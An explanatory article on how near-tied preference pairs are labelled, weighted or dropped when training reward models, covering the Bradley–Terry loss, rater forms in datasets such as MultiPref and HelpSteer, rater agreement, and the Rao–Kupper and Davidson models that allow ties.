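# Ties and Near-Ties in Preference Data: How They Are Recorded, Modelled and Discarded

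## How comparisons between two responses train a reward model

Preference data are records of which of two things people judged better. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, collect them because nobody can write a formula for a good answer, but most people can compare two answers and pick one. The data usually consist of preference pairs, each containing two responses to the same prompt and a judgment of which is better. The judge, or rater, may be a paid contractor, a user of the product or another language model. In many pairs, one response is so much better that any careful rater would pick it. Other pairs are near-ties, in which the responses are equal or almost equal in quality, whatever label the rater gave them.

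Developers turn many preference pairs into a training signal by fitting a reward model, which gives each response a score that agrees with people's preferences. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the standard construction, which starts from an existing language model and adds a small layer. The model reads the prompt and one response, and the added layer converts its internal state at the end of the response into a single score. Raters don't supply these scores, so developers train the model on many judgments of which of two responses a rater preferred.

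### The Bradley–Terry model and its loss

The bridge between scores and judgments is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 and which the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had already studied in the 1920s. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two responses, and Δ = r(A) − r(B) for the reward gap between them. The model sets the chance that a rater picks A at

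P(A beats B) = σ(Δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ)).

σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. When two responses have equal scores, each has an even chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scored response a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten to every score changes none of the probabilities, and a score of 4 has no meaning on its own. Elo chess ratings work the same way in different units, with a reward gap of 1 corresponding to about 174 Elo points.

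Fitting the reward model means finding the scores under which the recorded judgments are as probable as possible. In practice an optimizer minimizes the log loss, which for one pair is

loss = −log σ(Δ),

where Δ is now the score of the named winner minus the score of the loser. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the whole procedure as logistic regression on reward differences, which is accurate and takes some of the mystery out of it. The gradient of the loss with respect to the gap is −(1 − σ(Δ)), that is, minus the probability that the model still gives to the loser. The optimizer moves against the gradient, so a negative value means that the step widens the gap. For a single pair the numbers come out as follows.

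| Reward gap Δ | Probability of the named winner | Loss | Gradient with respect to Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | −0.500 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 | −0.269 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.049 | −0.047 |

The push to widen the gap weakens as the gap grows, by a factor of about ten between a gap of 0 and a gap of 3, but it never reaches zero. Widening the gap therefore always lowers the loss on a pair with a named winner. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) concludes that the reward gap has to go to infinity, and that a language model trained on such rewards overfits however heavily its developers penalize departures from the starting model.

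This calculation does not depend on whether the winner was actually the better response. Suppose the prompt asks for a color of the rainbow, the responses are "red" and "green", and a rater who has to choose clicks on "red". The correct gap is 0, but at that gap the gradient is −0.5, so the optimizer raises the score of "red" and lowers that of "green". It keeps doing this at gaps of 1 and 3, with smaller gradients. The size of the gradient is the probability that the model still assigns to the losing response. An equal pair whose gap is still near 0 therefore gets a stronger push than a clear-cut pair that the model already ranks correctly by a wide gap. The probability is about 0.5 for the equal pair and 0.047 for a clear-cut pair at a gap of 3.

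What can stop the drift is a label pointing the other way. If a second rater sees the same pair and clicks on "green", that label contributes a gradient of +0.731 at a gap of 1, which outweighs the −0.269 from the first. The average of the two losses has its minimum at a gap of exactly 0. A developer can get the same effect from a single record by storing a soft label, a training target between 0 and 1 in place of a single winner. With target μ for response A, the loss becomes

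loss = −μ log σ(Δ) − (1 − μ) log σ(−Δ),

and its gradient is σ(Δ) − μ. At μ = 0.5 the gradient is 0 at a gap of 0, +0.231 at a gap of 1 and +0.453 at a gap of 3, so the optimizer now pulls the two scores together, and harder the further apart they are.

Soft labels date back to the start of the field. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, 2017) trained software agents to play Atari games and move simulated robots by asking people to compare clips one to two seconds long. A rater could pick a clip, call the two equally good, or say they could not compare them. The researchers stored "equally good" as a target split evenly between the clips and left incomparable pairs out of the database. They also assumed a 10% chance that the rater answered at random, because people make mistakes at a steady rate even when the difference is obvious.

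In principle, the ordinary loss can handle equal responses if raters' guesses split evenly between them. *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (2024) includes a proposition that the Bradley–Terry model assigns a reward gap of 0 to "non-deterministic" preferences. This holds only for an even split, since a 70 to 30 split gives a gap of 0.85 under the same formula. It also assumes an ideal fit to unlimited data. Real datasets often hold only one label per pair, so opposing labels have to cancel across different pairs that happen to share features.

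The evidence on trained models suggests that the cancelling is incomplete. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) trained reward models on two datasets in which several people had judged each pair, and tested them on 500 held-out pairs from each. It recorded the probability that each model gave to its own higher-scoring response. On one of the datasets, MultiPref, a Bradley–Terry model fitted to majority labels averaged 0.79 on pairs where no rater rejected the majority's choice, and 0.66 on pairs that most raters had called a tie. These probabilities correspond to score gaps of roughly 1.3 and 0.7, so the agreed ties received about half the gap of the agreed preferences. A large public reward model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2, separated the two groups less well, averaging 0.84 and 0.76. Because this measure cannot fall below 0.5 and random error alone would lift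 it above that, the small difference between the two figures is more informative than the level of either. *Reward Lightning* (2026) reports the same pattern in reward models for generated video, which give tied pairs sizeable gaps and then confuse them with decisive preferences.

### What the scores are used for

If a reward model gives different scores to two equally good responses, the error can affect the language model trained on those scores. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the main use of these scores, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimizer adjusts the language model to earn higher scores. A penalty with strength β keeps the language model from straying too far from a reference model, normally a copy of itself from before this stage. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the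 known solution to this problem: the ideal language model multiplies the reference model's probability of each response by e^(r/β), where r is the response's score, and then rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. A reward gap of Δ between two responses therefore multiplies the odds between them by e^(Δ/β). With β at 0.5, a gap of 1 makes the higher-scoring response about 7.4 times as likely relative to the other as it was before. With β at 0.1, the factor is about 22,000. Small errors on near-ties can thus become large differences in behavior, though practical training stops well short of the ideal solution.

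Developers also use the scores without further training, in best-of-N sampling, by generating several responses and keeping the one with the highest score. This method depends only on which response scores higher, not on the size of the gap. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for reward models, also lists filtering training data as a use.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in the same paper, skips the separate reward model and applies the Bradley–Terry loss to the language model itself. It scores a response by comparing its probability under the model in training, π, with its probability under the reference model, π_ref: r = β log(π(response) / π_ref(response)). The gap Δ for a preference pair is the winner's score minus the loser's, and the loss is −log σ(Δ), as before. Each step raises the winner's probability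 and lowers the loser's, with a weight equal to the probability, given the current gap, that the loser would be preferred. If training starts from the reference model, every gap is initially 0 and every pair, including near-ties, has a weight of one half. Lambert points out that plain DPO cannot account for how strong a preference was.

### Three situations behind a near-tie

Whether the push on a near-tied pair is a mistake depends on why the pair is close. Three quite different situations produce one.

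The two responses may be equally good, in which case the right gap between their scores is 0 and any named winner is down to chance. The rainbow question comes from Malik and colleagues, whose benchmark includes a set of 102 prompts, named Ties, that each have many acceptable answers. A reward model does well on Ties if it scores every correct answer above every incorrect one and keeps the spread among the correct answers smaller than the gap between them and the incorrect ones. They want a small spread because a large one trains the language model to give less varied answers. Among the 21 models in the benchmark's list of top performers, scores on Ties ranged from 67.2 to 90.6 out of 100, and the model ranked first overall scored 81.2.

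A rater may also call a tie when one response is better by too little to notice. Christiano and colleagues used two kinds of judge. One was a program that read the true game score and declared indifference only when two clips had earned exactly the same score, usually zero. The other was a person, who was told to click "tie" if both clips looked about the same. A person's tie therefore covers a range of small differences that the program would have ranked. To illustrate how noisy such data can be, Lambert describes two responses, very close in content, that ChatGPT once asked him to compare. Fatigue, unclear instructions and lack of expertise, which *From Approximation to Emergence* lists among the influences on real labels, widen the range of differences that raters miss.

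For these pairs the right gap is small but not 0. A gap of 0.2 means that 55 raters in 100 would pick the better response. Distinguishing that from an even split with reasonable confidence (two standard errors) takes about 400 labels on the same pair, and few pairs get more than five. A single label still favours the better response slightly more often than not, so such labels hold some information across thousands of pairs.

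In the last situation, raters see a clear difference between the responses but disagree about which is better. Zhang and colleagues found this to be common. They counted a pair as diverging when its raters chose different winners, excluding pairs on which every rater reported a tie or only a slight preference. Raters diverged on 39% of pairs in MultiPref, which has four raters per pair, and 24% in HelpSteer2, which has three to five. On 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, some raters found one response significantly better while others found the other significantly better. Differences in length played a part in about 40% of the disagreements the researchers examined by hand. For example, when a prompt asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, one answer was 356 words long and the other 53. Outright errors played a part in 14% of the examined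 disagreements from MultiPref and 24% of those from HelpSteer2. The researchers conclude that most disagreement reflects personal taste or an unclear prompt, which undercuts the common practice of treating the minority vote as noise.

The right gap for a contested pair is harder to determine. Zhang and colleagues want the reward model to score the two responses equally or nearly so, since a large gap trains the language model to favour one group of raters. In their experiments, a second type of reward model, fitted to raters' 1-to-5 scores on HelpSteer2, gave an average gap of 1.57 when raters agreed on a preference, 1.22 when their preferences diverged and 0.86 when they agreed on a tie. The gap for contested pairs was therefore about midway between the other two. But a gap of 0 also loses information, because it treats firm, opposing opinions as indifference.

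If half the raters pick each response, they may all be indifferent, or they may be split into two equal camps with opposite preferences. The labels don't show which, and the Bradley–Terry fit is the same in both cases. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a formal result that when raters' preferences differ, pairwise choices alone cannot recover the distribution of those preferences, and that recovering it takes rankings of three or more responses. With only one label per pair, a near-tie also looks the same as a near-unanimous preference.

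Whoever assembles the training set has to decide what to do with pairs they suspect of being close, usually without knowing which situation they are in. They can keep the pair with its named winner and accept that training will push the two scores apart. They can weaken that push with a soft label or a loss that accounts for the strength of the preference. They can let raters say that neither response is better, and fit a model that treats a tie as a separate outcome, such as Rao and Kupper's or Davidson's. Or they can drop the pair, as HelpSteer2 did with high-disagreement examples in its first release. Dropping pairs is the easiest option, but it helps only if those pairs carried little information. Christiano and colleagues judged their own ties to be significantly informative as long as they were not too common.

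## The answers raters may give, and what they do with nearly equal pairs

How a dataset records a near-tie depends on the answers its raters could choose from. Without a "no difference" option, raters must name a winner, and the label may look exactly like one from a clear-cut pair. Developers have collected data with and without this option, and have also used compromises in which the rater names a winner and then grades how much better it is.

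### Forms with a tie button

Christiano and colleagues gave raters comparing video clips separate options for "equally good" and "can't compare". "Equally good" is a judgment about the clips, whereas "can't compare" may only mean that the rater did not understand what was happening. Most later forms have one button for both answers, or no button for either.

Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote on the replies, had two buttons for ties, "Tie" and "Both are bad", alongside "A is better" and "B is better". The published votes record the two kinds of tie separately, but the site's original rating code counted either one as half a win for each model. That is reasonable for ranking models. A reward model trained the same way would learn to give two useless answers equal scores, but not low ones, because the Bradley–Terry loss depends only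 on the difference between the scores.

MultiPref is a dataset of about 10,000 preference pairs, each judged by four raters. Raters could prefer either response or call a tie, and those with a preference also marked the better response as significantly or slightly better. The original release contained one combined label per pair. Zhang and colleagues later published the individual answers, so readers can tell whether the four raters were indifferent or disagreed.

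Meta let raters record ties when they compared its finished Llama chat models with competitors, but required them to pick a winner when they produced training data for the same models. In the comparisons, three raters judged each pair on a seven-point scale from "A is much better" through "About the same" to "B is much better", and the researchers reported wins, ties and losses (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023, *LLAMA 2*).

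### Forms that make the rater pick a winner

The simplest forced-choice form has two buttons, so it records which response the rater preferred but not how strongly. For Anthropic's 2022 dataset of helpful and harmless conversations, raters marked their choice on a scale from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other. The public release, which has about 166,000 comparisons by Touvron and colleagues' count, includes only a "chosen" and a "rejected" response for each pair, so anyone who trains on it cannot tell a near-tie from a strong preference.

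Stanford researchers kept the grades but discouraged raters from using the weaker ones. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, built a cheap test bed for training methods in which language models stand in for human raters, and checked it against judgments from 16 paid crowdworkers. The crowdworkers had four options:

- "Response 1 is better"
- "Response 1 is slightly better"
- "Response 2 is slightly better"
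- "Response 2 is better"

The guidelines defined "slightly better" as a very marginal advantage, to be chosen as rarely as possible. In one worked example, the instruction was to replace the first verb in "I love surfing" with a synonym, and the responses were "I hate surfing" and "I don't like surfing". Both are wrong in much the same way, so raters could pick either of the "slightly" options.

About 18% of the labels were "slightly better" in either direction. The researchers had introduced the option because some pairs differed only in punctuation or by a few characters, as one would expect when both responses are samples from the same model. For training, they treated "slightly better" as "better", so a pair that differed by a comma counted as much as a pair with one right and one wrong answer. They published the finer labels for others to study. Raters had been told to avoid the option,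 so 18% probably underestimates the share of pairs they found close.

Meta collected preference data for Llama 2 in a similar way, on a larger scale. Raters wrote a prompt, saw responses from two variants of the model, picked one, and graded their choice as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure". The last grade covers both a tiny difference and a lack of confidence, which Christiano and colleagues had kept separate. A rater who cannot follow the proof in either response would choose it, and so would one who finds two poems equally pleasant.

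Over 14 weekly batches, Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons, and the share in the bottom grade rose dramatically while the share of "significantly better" fell. Touvron and colleagues attribute this to improving models, since each batch used responses from newer versions and raters increasingly had to choose between two good answers. The proportion of near-ties therefore depends on the models being compared and grows as they improve. A rule that drops near-ties would remove the most data from the newest batches, which the researchers considered essential for keeping the reward model accurate on the current chat model. Meta kept near-ties for Llama 2 and used the grades in its training loss, but for Llama 3 it trained only on pairs from the top two grades.

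For prompts about safety, Meta's raters also recorded whether each response was safe. Both responses were safe in 47% of these pairs and unsafe in 35%. The safety question separates these two groups, which a preference label alone cannot do, much as "Both are bad" on Chatbot Arena separates ties between bad responses from other ties.

### From scores for single responses to a signed preference

NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets changed format over time. In HelpSteer (2023) and HelpSteer2 (2024), raters scored each response separately for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity on a five-point scale, stored as 0 to 4. A preference is the difference between two scores, and a tie is a difference of 0, which raters can produce without deciding that the responses are equal. Two responses can both score 3 for helpfulness even if every rater would pick the same one.

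Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, found that preferences computed from score differences worked poorly for training Bradley–Terry models. They therefore released direct comparisons of the same responses. After scoring both responses, each rater chose one of seven options. Raters could call either response "slightly better", "better" or "much better" than the other, which the dataset stores as 1, 2 and 3 when Response 2 wins and as −1, −2 and −3 when Response 1 wins. The seventh option, "Neither response is valid", is stored as −100.

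The scale has no 0 because the researchers wanted to discourage raters from avoiding a choice and make them look harder for small differences. Raters were supposed to use "Neither response is valid" for pairs so bad that picking a winner would be pointless, not for two decent answers that they found equal.

The guidelines reserved "slightly better" for minor differences or matters of taste, where the responses were equally correct and followed the instructions equally well. If a rater considered two responses tied in every respect but length, they were to prefer the shorter one, and use their own judgment only if the lengths were the same. Random guesses on tied pairs would partly cancel out, but raters who follow this rule all pick the same response, so the reward model learns to score shorter answers higher. NVIDIA may have wanted this, since the shorter of two equally good answers saves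 the reader time, but the dataset does not record which slight preferences came from the tie-break.

Between three and five raters judged each pair. The researchers averaged the three most similar answers and rounded the result to the nearest whole number. They removed the 10% of pairs whose three closest answers spanned more than two points. Of the remaining 9,125 pairs, 22% had an overall preference of 0. The researchers also left these out of training because they considered such labels unreliable, which reduced the dataset to 7,118 pairs. Another 33.3% of the 9,125 had an overall preference of "slightly better", so more than half were at the near-tie end of the scale, compared with 18% of labels in AlpacaFarm.

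A pair gets an overall 0 only if all its retained raters chose "slightly better" but disagreed about which response was better. Raters could not enter 0, and the spread filter removes any pair whose three closest answers include, say, both −1 and 2, so −1 and 1 are the only opposing answers that can remain together. The filter removes most pairs on which raters had strong opposing preferences.

Even the 22% misses some near-ties, because the procedure keeps the answers that agree. Suppose every rater chooses "slightly better" for a pair and picks the direction by tossing a coin. With three raters, the directions conflict 75% of the time, and the pair gets a 0. With four raters, the pair gets a 0 only if they split two-two, which happens 37.5% of the time. With five raters, the pair never gets a 0, because at least three of them must agree and the procedure keeps those answers. The pair would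 then enter the training set as a unanimous slight preference, even though all five raters guessed.

This affects one of the main arguments for forcing a choice. Among pairs whose responses had the same helpfulness score, 45.5% had a consistent preference for one response, which Wang and colleagues take as evidence that direct comparison picks up differences that separate scores miss. It may well do so, but raters tossing coins would also produce "consistent" preferences in 25% of pairs with three raters, 62.5% with four and all pairs with five. Careful raters who followed the rule about shorter answers would produce them too. The 45.5% on its own does not show how many of those preferences reflect a difference in quality.

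NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) kept the same seven options, number of raters per pair and averaging for its 40,476 pairs. The responses came from 17 language models, and raters also had to justify each choice in a sentence or two. The public release includes pairs with an overall score of 0 for others to experiment with, but the researchers did not train their own reward models on them.

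The newer dataset also shows how much the share of near-ties can vary when raters use the same form. In three of its four parts (general prompts, science and code), preferences cluster around −2 and 2. In the multilingual part they cluster around 0, as they had in the 2024 data. The researchers suggest two possible reasons. Scale AI, which recruited raters for the first three parts, may have trained them to give stronger judgments than Translated did for the multilingual part. The multilingual prompts, which came from ShareGPT, an older collection of ChatGPT conversations, may also have been easier, so that weak and strong models gave similar answers.

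Neither explanation fits on its own. Scale AI also supplied the raters for the 2024 data, which has its peak at 0. The code prompts also came from ShareGPT, yet the preferences on them have two peaks. A change in Scale AI's instructions between the projects, or some mixture of causes, could account for the pattern. A developer who uses the proportion of slight labels to measure how close the responses were may also be measuring the rating company's habits.

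### What people do when there is nothing to choose between

When food scientists give tasters two samples of the same product and ask which one they prefer, most tasters name one. Even when tasters can answer "no preference", only a minority do. Some researchers therefore use the results for identical samples as the baseline when they test two different products, instead of assuming that equal products would draw only "no preference" answers.

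These trials weaken the case for forced choice, but they also show the limits of a tie button. Survey research that Wang and colleagues cite found that forced ranking gives more differentiated answers than separate ratings. But tasters also give differentiated answers about identical samples, so such answers don't guarantee that people noticed a difference. If most people ignore "no preference" even when samples are identical, a dataset collected with a tie button will still record winners for many equal pairs. A developer could measure the problem by mixing a few pairs of identical responses into the queue and counting how often raters use each grade.

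When raters have little to go on, irrelevant cues can determine which response they choose. In HelpSteer2-Preference, Response 2 won more often than Response 1, by 41.6% to 36.5%. Most of the gap came from slight preferences, where Response 2 led by 18.5% to 14.8%, compared with 23.1% to 21.7% for the two stronger grades combined. The paper offers two possible causes. Stronger models may have written more of the second responses, or raters may favour the response they read last. If the second responses were better, strong preferences should have favoured them at least as much as slight ones did, so the larger gap among slight preferences suggests that reading order had an effect, though the numbers are too small to be sure.

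Language models used as raters also have trouble with close pairs. Dubois and colleagues found that ChatGPT often gave replies like "Neither is better, this depends on personal preferences", even when explicitly told to choose. Their software could not process such answers, so they lowered the probability of words such as "Neither" and "Both" and raised that of the words they wanted, but a winner obtained this way hardly counts as a judgment.

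Repeated labels from a single language model don't solve the problem, because the model may give the same arbitrary answer every time. AlpacaFarm found that one answer differed from the majority of three others 35% of the time for human raters, but only 10% of the time for GPT-4 with a fixed prompt. To imitate human inconsistency, it had to combine 13 simulated raters and flip a quarter of the resulting labels. It also shuffled the order of the responses, since simulated raters often preferred whichever came first.

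### How far raters agree at each grade

Raters often disagree, and the "slightly better" option captures only part of that disagreement. In AlpacaFarm, a crowdworker agreed with the majority of three others on 66% of pairs. Guessing still produces agreement half the time, so if all the disagreement came from guessing, people would have been guessing on about two-thirds of pairs. Yet only 18% of labels were "slightly better". Even if all of those had been coin tosses, raters would have agreed with the majority on only about 70% of the remaining pairs. So a good part of the disagreement concerned pairs on which raters called one response better without qualification.

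Researchers often measure agreement on graded scales with a weighted version of Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly. The weighting penalizes a disagreement between −3 and 3 far more than one between −1 and 1. Zhang and colleagues report 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for preferences computed from HelpSteer2 scores. Wang and colleagues report 0.489, which they call moderate, for the raw answers on the signed scale.

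The reported figure rises to 0.843 after the researchers keep the three closest answers and remove pairs with a wide spread, and then to 0.878 after they remove pairs with an overall 0. Both steps select answers and pairs partly for agreement, so they would raise the figure even if the raters had been no better. The two higher figures therefore measure the consistency of the finished dataset, and only the unfiltered 0.489 measures agreement among the raters.

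On agreement at each grade, the evidence is indirect. Touvron and colleagues state that human raters agreed more often on clearly different responses than on similar ones, but they give no figures. They do report how often their reward models ranked a pair the same way as the human label. One model learned to score helpfulness and the other safety, and the results on held-out pairs were:

| Grade given by the rater | Helpfulness model, helpfulness pairs | Safety model, safety pairs |
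|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better / unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| All pairs | 63.2% | 64.5% |

At the bottom grade, both models did only slightly better than chance. The models may be too crude to detect small differences that raters saw, or the labels may be so arbitrary that no model could predict them. Since the raters described themselves as unsure, arbitrary labels are probably at least part of the reason.

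The table also gives a rough idea of how many pairs were close. The bottom row must reflect how many pairs each grade contained, because the simple average of the four grades would be about 66% for helpfulness, not 63.2%. For the overall figures to be as low as they are, at least a third of the helpfulness pairs and at least 56% of the safety pairs must have received one of the lower two grades. The true shares are likely to be higher, because these minimums assume that no pair was rated "significantly better" or "slightly better".

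In HelpSteer3-Preference, kappa was 0.857 in the multilingual part, where raters gave the most hedged answers, and between 0.894 and 0.897 in the other three parts. The difference may have little to do with how hard the pairs were, because kappa tends to fall when answers bunch together, even if raters make errors of the same size.

### A tie vote and a split vote

An even split can come from indifference or from firm disagreement, and the format decides whether a developer can tell which. Suppose four raters judge one pair. They might all see no difference, or two might find A slightly better and two B slightly better, or two might find A much better and two B. The records would look like this:

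| What the raters think | Forced choice without grades | NVIDIA's signed scale after processing | MultiPref's individual answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four see no difference | Any split, depending on guesses | 0 or a slight preference, depending on guesses | Four ties |
| Two slightly prefer A, two slightly prefer B | Two votes each | 0, left out of training | Two slight preferences each way |
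| Two strongly prefer A, two strongly prefer B | Two votes each | Removed for disagreement | Two significant preferences each way |

NVIDIA's process does separate the last two cases, because the spread filter catches strong disagreement before the averaging. It then excludes both from training.

Raters can disagree strongly even when responses look alike in the respect that matters most. In 20% of the MultiPref disagreements that Zhang and colleagues examined, both responses refused the user's request. To a rater who cares only about whether the model complied, such a pair is a tie. Others may care whether the refusal lectures the user, suggests an alternative or recommends professional help. Another 20% involved ambiguous prompts. For instance, when a user told the model to pretend to be a database server, one response described itself as a server and the other began to act like one, and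 each made sense on some reading of the request.

Language models that act as judges show the same difference. The researchers took a widely used prompt for comparing two responses and counted how often the judge named a winner. On MultiPref it did so for 73.1% of pairs on which raters agreed about the winner, 42.6% of pairs that most raters had called a tie, and 73.8% of pairs on which raters diverged. The judge sometimes recognised a tie, but it named a winner for contested pairs about as often as for clear ones. On HelpSteer2 the pattern was weaker, with 64.6%, 51.9% and 57.3% respectively. A developer who uses such a judge to produce training labels would therefore tend to get a winner for contested pairs and no sign that people had disagreed.

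The researchers examined the consequences for WildBench, where a language model grades answers to real users' prompts. They used a reward model to find the 50 prompts most likely to divide raters. In 21 of these, some models complied and others refused, and the judge preferred compliance every time. On six ambiguous prompts, a model asked for clarification instead of answering, and it lost on five of them. These samples are small and the researchers selected them for being divisive, but they suggest that the judge consistently favours one kind of response on questions where people disagree.

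Zhang and colleagues found that a small reward gap from an ordinary reward model was no better than chance at identifying pairs on which raters strongly disagreed. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen contested pair above a randomly chosen pair without such disagreement. Guessing scores 0.5, and ordinary reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49. A filter that drops pairs with a small reward gap would therefore remove contested pairs no better than random selection.

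Their alternative is a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each response, given by a mean and a variance, so the difference between two responses also has a range. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant preference, with the same cut-offs in the other direction. The researchers trained the model to match the proportions of raters who gave each answer. Four tie votes should produce a narrow range around 0, while two significant preferences in each direction should produce a wide one, even though the average difference is 0 in both cases.

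This model's training procedure also assumes that the more raters called a pair a tie, the more strongly their opinions of the two responses rise and fall together. Someone who dislikes one of two near-identical answers will probably dislike the other, so raters can differ widely about how good each answer is without disagreeing about which is better.

On MultiPref, the new model scored 0.615 at detecting contested pairs and predicted individual raters' choices with 66.4% accuracy, about the same as the best ordinary model's 66.3%. On HelpSteer2, it scored 0.582 at detecting contested pairs. An older model with means and variances, which ignored tie votes and did not distinguish slight from significant preferences, scored 0.549 on MultiPref, with 53.3% accuracy. The two models also differed in other ways, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from using tie votes and preference strength.

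The researchers argue for detecting disagreement this way partly because it is cheaper than asking several people about every pair. At the $0.25 per judgment that AlpacaFarm paid, four raters on each of 10,000 pairs cost $10,000, which would also buy single labels for 40,000 pairs. But the model must first learn from pairs labelled by several raters, and with scores of about 0.6 it would miss many contested pairs and flag many that are not contested.

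## Probability models that allow a tie: Rao–Kupper and Davidson

The Bradley–Terry model gives a tie no probability, because the chance that A wins and the chance that B wins add up to 1. A developer can still fit the model to ties by storing each one as a soft label of 0.5. But the fitted model does not predict how often raters will call a tie, so the developer cannot check it against the ties that raters recorded.

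Statisticians who analysed taste tests and consumer trials faced the same problem long before language models. In 1967 P. V. Rao and L. L. Kupper argued that a model without ties wastes some of the information in "no preference" answers, and they added a tie as a third outcome to Bradley–Terry. R. R. Davidson published a different version in 1970. Each version adds one tie parameter, ν (nu), which sets how often raters call equally good responses a tie.

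Both models are easier to write with strengths than with scores. The strength of a response is e raised to the power of its score, so a = e^r(A) and b = e^r(B). The Bradley–Terry chance that A wins, σ(Δ), then equals a / (a + b), and a reward gap of Δ means a is e^Δ times b.

### Rao and Kupper's threshold of perception

Rao and Kupper started from a derivation of Bradley–Terry that Bradley described in 1953. Suppose a rater perceives the gap Δ plus a random error that varies between comparisons, and picks A whenever the total is above 0. If the errors follow the logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped like the normal distribution but has somewhat heavier tails, the chance of picking A is exactly σ(Δ).

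As Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) recount in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Rao and Kupper reasoned that a judge whose senses are too dull to detect a small difference has no real preference to report. They therefore added a threshold, α. The rater picks A if the perceived difference is above α, picks B if it is below −α, and calls a tie if it falls in between:

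P(A wins) = σ(Δ − α)

P(B wins) = σ(−Δ − α)

Now write ν for e^α. The first line becomes 1 / (1 + νb/a), which is a / (a + νb), and the second becomes b / (b + νa). Subtracting both from 1 leaves the tie:

P(tie) = (ν² − 1)ab / ((a + νb)(b + νa)).

At ν = 1 the threshold is 0 and the formulas reduce to Bradley–Terry. For two responses of equal strength, the probability of a tie is (ν − 1) / (ν + 1). At ν = 3 this probability is one half and the threshold is ln 3, or about 1.10. Since the logistic error has a standard deviation of about 1.8, a rater with ν = 3 calls a tie whenever the perceived difference is within about 0.6 standard deviations of zero.

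At a reward gap of 1, a is 2.718 and b is 1. If ν = 3, A wins with probability 2.718 / (2.718 + 3) = 0.4754 and B wins with probability 1 / (1 + 3 × 2.718) = 0.1092. The probability of a tie is the remaining 0.4154.

### Davidson's geometric mean

The threshold changes the odds between the two responses. In the example just given, A is 2.72 times as strong as B but wins 4.35 times as often. Davidson avoided this by starting from the choice axiom of the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, under which the relative chances of picking two options depend only on their strengths, not on which other options are available. A tie button is another option, so adding it should leave the ratio of A's wins to B's wins at a/b.

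That settles the ratio of wins but not the number of ties. Davidson made the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two strengths, √(ab), which gives

P(A wins) = a / (a + b + 2ν√(ab))

P(tie) = 2ν√(ab) / (a + b + 2ν√(ab)).

The geometric mean makes ties most common between equals and rarer as the gap widens, because it shrinks relative to the sum of the strengths as they move apart. For strengths of 9 and 1, it is 3, while the ordinary average is 5. With the ordinary average, (a + b)/2, ties would be equally common at every reward gap, because the tie term would always be the same fraction of the total. Firth, Kosmidis and Turner (2019), in *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties*, add that the geometric mean has the same units as the strengths, so ν keeps its meaning if all the strengths are rescaled.

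For equal responses, the probability of a tie is ν / (1 + ν), which is one half at ν = 1. Setting ν = 0 gives Bradley–Terry. At a gap of 1, √(ab) is 1.649, so with ν = 1 the denominator is 2.718 + 1 + 3.297 = 7.016. A wins with probability 2.718 / 7.016 = 0.3875, B wins with probability 0.1425, and they tie with probability 0.4700. A is again 2.72 times as likely to win as B. If a developer sets the ties aside, the remaining outcomes follow Bradley–Terry exactly.

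H. A. David, who wrote a standard textbook on paired comparisons, objected that draws have no effect on the estimated gap between two players in Davidson's model, and *Tied Pools and Drawn Games* (2025) makes the same objection. Suppose that 100 raters judge one pair, 10 prefer A, 5 prefer B and 85 call a tie. Davidson's model estimates the gap as ln 2, or 0.69, the same as if the 85 had not voted. Most people would say that 85 ties are evidence of a small gap. The Rao–Kupper model takes some account of them and estimates the gap as 0.37.

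However, the objection assumes that ν is estimated from that one pair. If ν is fixed or shared across many pairs, ties do shrink the gap under Davidson's model. With ν held at 1, the 15 votes that picked a winner would give a gap of 1.39 on their own, and adding the 85 ties reduces it to 0.20. Reward models need a shared ν because few pairs have enough labels to estimate a separate one.

### Two judgments at half the gap

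Davidson's formula with ν = 1 has an exact interpretation as a pair of ordinary Bradley–Terry judgments. The denominator a + b + 2√(ab) is the square of √a + √b, so

P(A wins) = (√a / (√a + √b))² = σ(Δ/2)²

P(tie) = 2 × σ(Δ/2) × σ(−Δ/2).

Taking the square root of a strength halves the score, so the formula gives the same probabilities as two independent judgments, each made at half the reward gap. A wins if both judgments favour A, and the pair ties if they disagree. At a gap of 2, each judgment favours A with probability σ(1) = 0.731, so A wins with probability 0.731² = 0.534 and the pair ties with probability 2 × 0.731 × 0.269 = 0.393.

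Rao and Kupper's rater looks at a pair once and reports a tie if the difference is faint. The rater in this story looks twice and reports a tie if the two looks conflict, so the ties come from inconsistency rather than insensitivity. Both raters report a tie on half of all equal pairs.

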